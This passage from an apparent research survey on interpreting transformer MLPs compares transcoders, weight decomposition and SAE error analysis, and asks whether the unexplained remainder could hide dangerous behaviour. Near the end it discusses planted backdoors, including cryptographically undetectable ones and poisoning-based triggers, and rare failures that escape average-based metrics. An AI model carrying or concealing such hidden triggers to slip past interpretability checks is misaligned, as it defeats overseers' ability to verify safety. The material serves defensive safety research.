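Completeness gives partial credit for a path that later runs into an error, while the replacement score gives none. The best completeness score is 1. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" to mean the effect that remains after they ablate a circuit, so the best score on their measure is 0.

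The published figures for transcoders with 10 million features are:

| Type | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

With cross-layer transcoders, about 39% of the influence on the output starts from an error. The explained 61% includes paths that attention heads carry straight from a token to the output, so not all of it is MLP computation.

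The graphs that people read explain less than the full graphs, because researchers remove most of the nodes to make them manageable. For one acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Errors also aren't spread evenly over prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request containing scrambled words, almost every node on those words was an error, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* likewise describes error nodes as especially influential on complex, rare or unusual prompts. An explanation could therefore score well on average but fail on the inputs people most want explained.

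Even graphs with low error would leave parts of the computation unexplained. They show what information attention moved, but not why a head attended where it did. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option, but does not show how the model identified that option as correct. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although the model may give an answer because something switched off a feature for declining to answer.

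### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder imitates an MLP's outputs with a network of its own. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's original weights into parts. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

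where each subcomponent *c* reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

For every token, a separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 may therefore be off, on or anywhere in between, and training aims to keep the model's output the same in all these cases. The method tests random combinations of these multipliers and also searches for the combinations that change the output most.

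This guards against discarding subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removes all seemingly unimportant subcomponents at once could discard the pair. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so here both must count as important.

About 10,000 subcomponents were used in total, and a typical token needed 205 of them across attention and MLPs. Braun and colleagues measured the subcomponents' next-token prediction losses on text from the model's training distribution. For each loss, they also checked how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the same value.

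| What runs | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The loss rises by only 0.23 in the last row, but the model had already reached the resulting loss after about an eighth of its training. A small difference in average loss can therefore reflect a lot of learned computation.

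The subcomponents explain fairly specifically what MLPs do. After "< u , v", the model predicted ">" with probability 0.547. Removing one subcomponent from each of the last two MLPs reduced this to 0.046 and raised the probability of other closing symbols. The model still had the information that something was open, but not that it was an angle bracket.

The method divides the matrices before and after the neurons, but it doesn't yet explain how subcomponents combine inside the nonlinearity, which is the hardest part of an MLP to understand. Braun and colleagues regard their graphs as showing how strongly subcomponents influence one another on a prompt, but not what function each one computes.

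### Dense MLPs as hidden mixtures of experts

Boix-Adsera proposes that MLPs in ordinary transformers behave approximately like mixtures of experts, with only a small part of the computation active on each input. The argument starts from evidence that activations are sums of a few directions from a large set. For example, if every input is one of *d* perpendicular vectors, a mixture with one single-neuron expert for each vector can copy the input to the output with only one expert active, while an ordinary MLP needs at least *d* neurons.

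Boix-Adsera proves a more general version. When inputs combine a few nearly perpendicular directions, a mixture of experts can approximate any linear function with only a few experts active. The same holds for some nonlinear functions, as long as the directions interact in simple ways. When inputs come from a normal distribution with no preferred directions, a mixture with few active neurons cannot even copy its input unless it has an enormous number of experts.

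The experiments used mixtures with single-neuron experts, trained to imitate the middle MLP of three small models, the largest with 410 million parameters. In some cases a mixture matched an ordinary MLP that used eight times as many active neurons. This advantage vanished on artificial inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so it depends on other structure in the real activations.

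In Pythia-70M, one such mixture with 256 active neurons left 2.3% of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the missing vector is about 15% as long as the output's typical deviation from its average. The experiments didn't replace the MLP with the mixture in the model, so they don't show how the missing part affects predictions. To understand a mixture of 100,000 tiny experts, someone would also have to find out what each one does.

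### What fraction of behaviour each method reproduces

These results don't add up to a single percentage, because the researchers measured different effects on different inputs.

| Method | What it reproduces | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 neurons | Nearly all of the logit difference that depends on MLP neurons | Four patterns of agreement sentences |
| Features of one transcoder | Most of the preference for later years | 100 prompts about years |
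| Cross-layer transcoder | The top token in 50% of cases | Correct but less confident predictions |
| Weight subcomponents | A loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 | Text like the training data |
| Mixture of experts | About 98% of the variance in one MLP's output | Wikipedia text |

The neuron result is the most complete, but it covers only a choice between two verb forms. Methods that must handle varied text lose much more. None of these experiments replaced all the MLPs of a large model on ordinary text without a substantial loss.

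The results of direct comparisons depend on how researchers set them up. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but their neuron baseline dropped neurons with low activations. Arora and colleagues point out that selecting neurons by attribution would have been a fairer test. Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their model and found that weight subcomponents gave a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's output. When they trained both on the same objective, the subcomponents no longer always gave a lower loss.

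### Matching the output by a different computation

A substitute can reproduce the original's output without computing it the same way. As an extreme case, Braun and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate part for every training example, where each part produces the model's answer to that example. It would match the model perfectly on those examples but reveal nothing about how the model works.

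Cross-layer transcoders pose a milder version of this risk, because one feature can write to many layers and so skip steps that the model takes. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version moves all the Copenhagen features to the first layer and hides this interaction. Shorter paths make its graphs easier to read, but some of that simplicity may come from the transcoder rather than the model.

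*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same outputs. Common penalties on feature activity encouraged this, because the one-step circuits can use fewer active features. The paper also reports preliminary signs of it in real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes gave very different explanations of the same behaviour.

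Changing a feature and checking the effects is a stronger test than matching the output. Ameisen and colleagues made such changes in both the local replacement and the real model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for steps between nearby layers than for long chains of steps.

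Explanations that use the model's own weights can also mislead, depending on which parts are kept. After "The princess lost", Braun and colleagues' model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895, and they form an appealing explanation in which one path carries the gender of "princess" and another uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to switch the discarded subcomponents partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a graph of 150 subcomponents, the same kind of search lowered the probability only to 0.443. The six can produce the answer on their own, but in the full model other parts have to suppress competing predictions.

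The most damaging combination may be too strict a standard, since it can exploit accidental interference between parts that the model never uses together. Braun and colleagues don't know how well a good explanation should withstand such combinations, but they suspect that most circuits found by switching everything else off at once have the same weakness. The 200-neuron agreement circuit passed a test of that kind, with all the other neurons held at their averages. Letting some of those neurons vary again would show whether the circuit works only when they are held fixed.

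## What the unexplained part of an MLP could contain

Every current method for explaining MLPs leaves out part of the computation. Even if that part is small, finding nothing dangerous in the explanation does not show that the model is safe. A safety claim has to hold on every input that matters, but the scores for how much of the model's behavior an explanation reproduces are averages, so an explanation can score well and still miss dangerous behavior on some of those inputs.

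### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose researchers replace an MLP with an interpretable substitute that lacks one of its behaviours. Where that behaviour matters, the original model gives its next token a probability of 0.9, and the substitute gives the same token about 0.00004. The difference is 10 nats. If this happens on one token in 100,000, the average loss on the original model's output rises by only

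$$10 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.0001 \text{ nats}.$$

Current substitutes are far less precise than this. The weight subcomponents of Braun and colleagues raised a small model's loss by 0.23 nats, an increase that could hide about 2,300 such behaviours. Yet a model that writes a billion tokens would show each of these behaviours about 10,000 times.

More generally, for any non-negative measure of error, an average error of ε allows an error of size *t* on a fraction ε/*t* of inputs. That fraction can also grow once people start using the model, because a change in the kind of input it receives can make its worst failures much more likely (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*).

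Explained variance is an even weaker basis for a safety claim, because one direction can dominate it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B, and these SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance. About 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, produced by a few enormous activations. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained.

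Variance is also a poor guide to importance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into two components. The smaller component held only 6–7% of the variance, but replacing it with the corresponding component from another concept put that other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger component did so in 5% of trials.

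### Five candidates

At least five kinds of computation could make up the remainder, probably in some mixture.

| Candidate | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Noise | Swapping the remainder between unrelated inputs changes nothing, even on unusual inputs |
| Generic processing | The remainder is similar on all inputs, and its average works as a replacement |
| Many small heuristics | Removing one piece changes little, but removing many changes a lot, and each piece responds to a narrow, recurring situation |
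| Responses to rare inputs | The remainder has almost no effect on most text but a large effect on a few identifiable inputs |
| Planted behaviour | A specific trigger produces an unrelated output, and researchers can trace this to tampering with the training data or weights |

Noise is the hardest of these possibilities to establish. An MLP's output is a fixed function of its input, so "noise" here can only mean variation that has no consequences, and testing sampled inputs can't rule out consequences on other inputs. Planted behaviour may look exactly like an ordinary response to a rare input when viewed from inside the model. The two differ in origin, so the training history may be more informative than the activations.

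### Structure in what sparse autoencoders miss

Researchers can test whether an explanation's error is random by trying to predict it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for SAEs trained on the residual streams of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They split the stream into three parts:

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + Bx + r(x).$$

The matrix *B* gives the best linear prediction of the SAE's error from *x*, and $r(x)$ is the part of the error that this prediction misses.

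The error was far from random. On new tokens, a linear function of the stream explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The matrix *B* explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its coordinates. Large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a wider SAE may not help much with the passages hardest to explain.

In the middle layers, widening the SAE at a fixed sparsity shrank the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part, $r(x)$, about the same size. The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer features that an SAE could still learn. An SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the linear part, and its units were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in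 proportion to their size.

Some of the error comes from subjects that general SAEs cover poorly. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trained a second SAE on the error of a general one and found units for chemistry that the general SAE lacked. The new units scored 0.75 on one interpretability test and the general SAE's units scored 0.67, but the two scores come from different texts. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. Both results suggest that part of the linear error consists of specialised features that general SAEs haven't learned.

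The unexplained part may also contain generic processing. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) studied SAE units that are active on a large share of tokens. Some track position in the text, and others regulate how certain the model's prediction is. When they removed the directions these units use and trained a new SAE, few such units appeared, so the original units reflect something in the model. An SAE's training penalises frequent activity, so similar processing could easily end up in the SAE's error.

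These studies are mostly about the residual stream, and the errors of MLP replacements may differ. The survey reports that removing residual-stream errors from a circuit severely damages its performance, while removing the errors at attention and MLP outputs damages it less. But that comparison is also an average over ordinary examples of a task.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a source of error specific to MLPs. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, and two features contribute 0.8 and 0.7 to its input. Neither feature activates the neuron alone, but together they produce an output of 0.5. An approximation that considers only the dominant feature at each neuron gives zero. If the two features rarely occur together, the average error is tiny even though the approximation misses the neuron's entire response to the combination.

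### What a guarantee would need

Researchers can rule out a dangerous response only with a bound that covers every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested how much an explanation of how a model works helps to prove such a bound. The study trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. The head attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it.

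The simplest proof is to run a model on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million). This doesn't scale to language, where a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ four-token prompts. Shorter proofs use the explanation to handle many inputs at once. For anything the explanation doesn't cover, the researchers assume the values that would reduce accuracy most.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
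|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's computational paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the head attends | 2 million | 70.2% |
| As above, with a cruder bound on one approximation | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the proof changes. Small unexplained parts weaken a proof significantly because it has to allow for all their errors pointing the same way. For example, ten parts that can each shift a logit difference by 0.5 could together shift it by 5. If their signs were random, the typical shift would be only about 1.6, but a proof can't assume this without an account of how the parts interact. Gross and colleagues regard this compounding of errors as a key obstacle.

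Other guarantees cover fewer inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably approximate the full model at every point within a small distance of chosen inputs. This rules out large differences between the circuit and the model near those inputs, but the model could still respond to a trigger far from all of them.

### An MLP that computes an integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended compact proofs to the MLP in a one-layer transformer. The transformer adds two numbers *a* and *b* and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier research had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

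The model represents each number as an angle on a circle, at a few different frequencies *k*. Attention has fixed, equal weights in this model, so it simply averages the two representations. The result encodes the angle *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, which the MLP has to double. Each neuron has a phase $\varphi_i$, which determines the angles it responds to, and it writes to the logits with twice that phase. The phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

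$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer *c* is the correct sum.

This account let Yip and colleagues bound the approximation error for all 3,481 pairs of numbers at once, in a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons and possible answers. Without it, checking the MLP means running it on every pair or accepting a very loose bound. They proved that the error is at most 48–70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, but the true error is only 3–5%. Even with a good explanation, the bound was more than ten times too high because they had no efficient way to show how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

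In the same MLP, a small remainder can matter on particular inputs. At each frequency, the main algorithm's logits include the factor |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so the algorithm barely distinguishes the answers when this factor is near zero. For most neurons, the main frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in their input. The rest usually includes a weaker signal at twice that frequency, which raises the correct logit when the factor is near zero.

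### Estimates instead of proofs

Researchers could use the weights to estimate how often a failure occurs instead of seeking a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through a network without running the network on any particular input. For wide MLPs with random weights, the method is significantly more accurate than random sampling. In principle, such a method could reveal a dangerous event that nobody has observed.

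However, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper on this method, notes that the method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation. Trained networks are much harder. The Center says that even matching random sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models, would be a major research breakthrough.

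### Planted behaviour

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that behaviour planted in a model can be undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, in some cases even to someone with full access to the model.

This worry is more limited when attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples, the case Kaneko (2026) considers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Any training process that plants a trigger rule this way is also a method for learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule.

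Experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters were consistent with this. For a learnable rule, the attacker's accuracy was 86–94% and the defender's 85–93%. For a rule that ordinary training can't learn, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which access to the model's weights doesn't automatically provide.

### Unexplained does not mean hidden

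None of this is evidence that MLPs contain dangerous behaviour, because a method can also fail on harmless computation. For example, SAEs break activations into separate directions, so they may need many units to approximate a representation that lies along a curve. Large errors may then come more from the method's assumptions than from anything unusual in the model.

Attention heads can also contain unexplained computation. Gross and colleagues studied models without MLPs but still could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies. The missing causes of GPT-2 Small's indirect-object errors also included attention heads.

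Even the explained part of a model may be misunderstood. In a test described in the survey, people looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in BERT. They found patterns for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. A convincing description of a unit is therefore weak evidence of what the unit does. Delisle and Tan also found that an average of 47 of the 50 SAE units that mattered most in GPT-2 had no counterpart in a second training run.

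Behavioural tests can catch some of what explanations miss because they run the whole model, including the parts nobody can explain. If a failure occurs on one prompt in 100,000, testing 300,000 random prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reaching the same chance for a failure on one prompt in a billion would take 3 billion prompts.

Wu and Hilton tested two more efficient methods for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in small transformers. Searching for inputs that cause the outputs gave more accurate estimates than extrapolating from the model's logits, and both methods outperformed random sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a method that needs 10–20 times fewer samples for harmful outputs with a probability of around 1 in 10,000, but it requires existing examples of the harmful output. These estimates also apply only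 to the prompts that researchers choose to consider, so they can miss a trigger that those prompts don't include.
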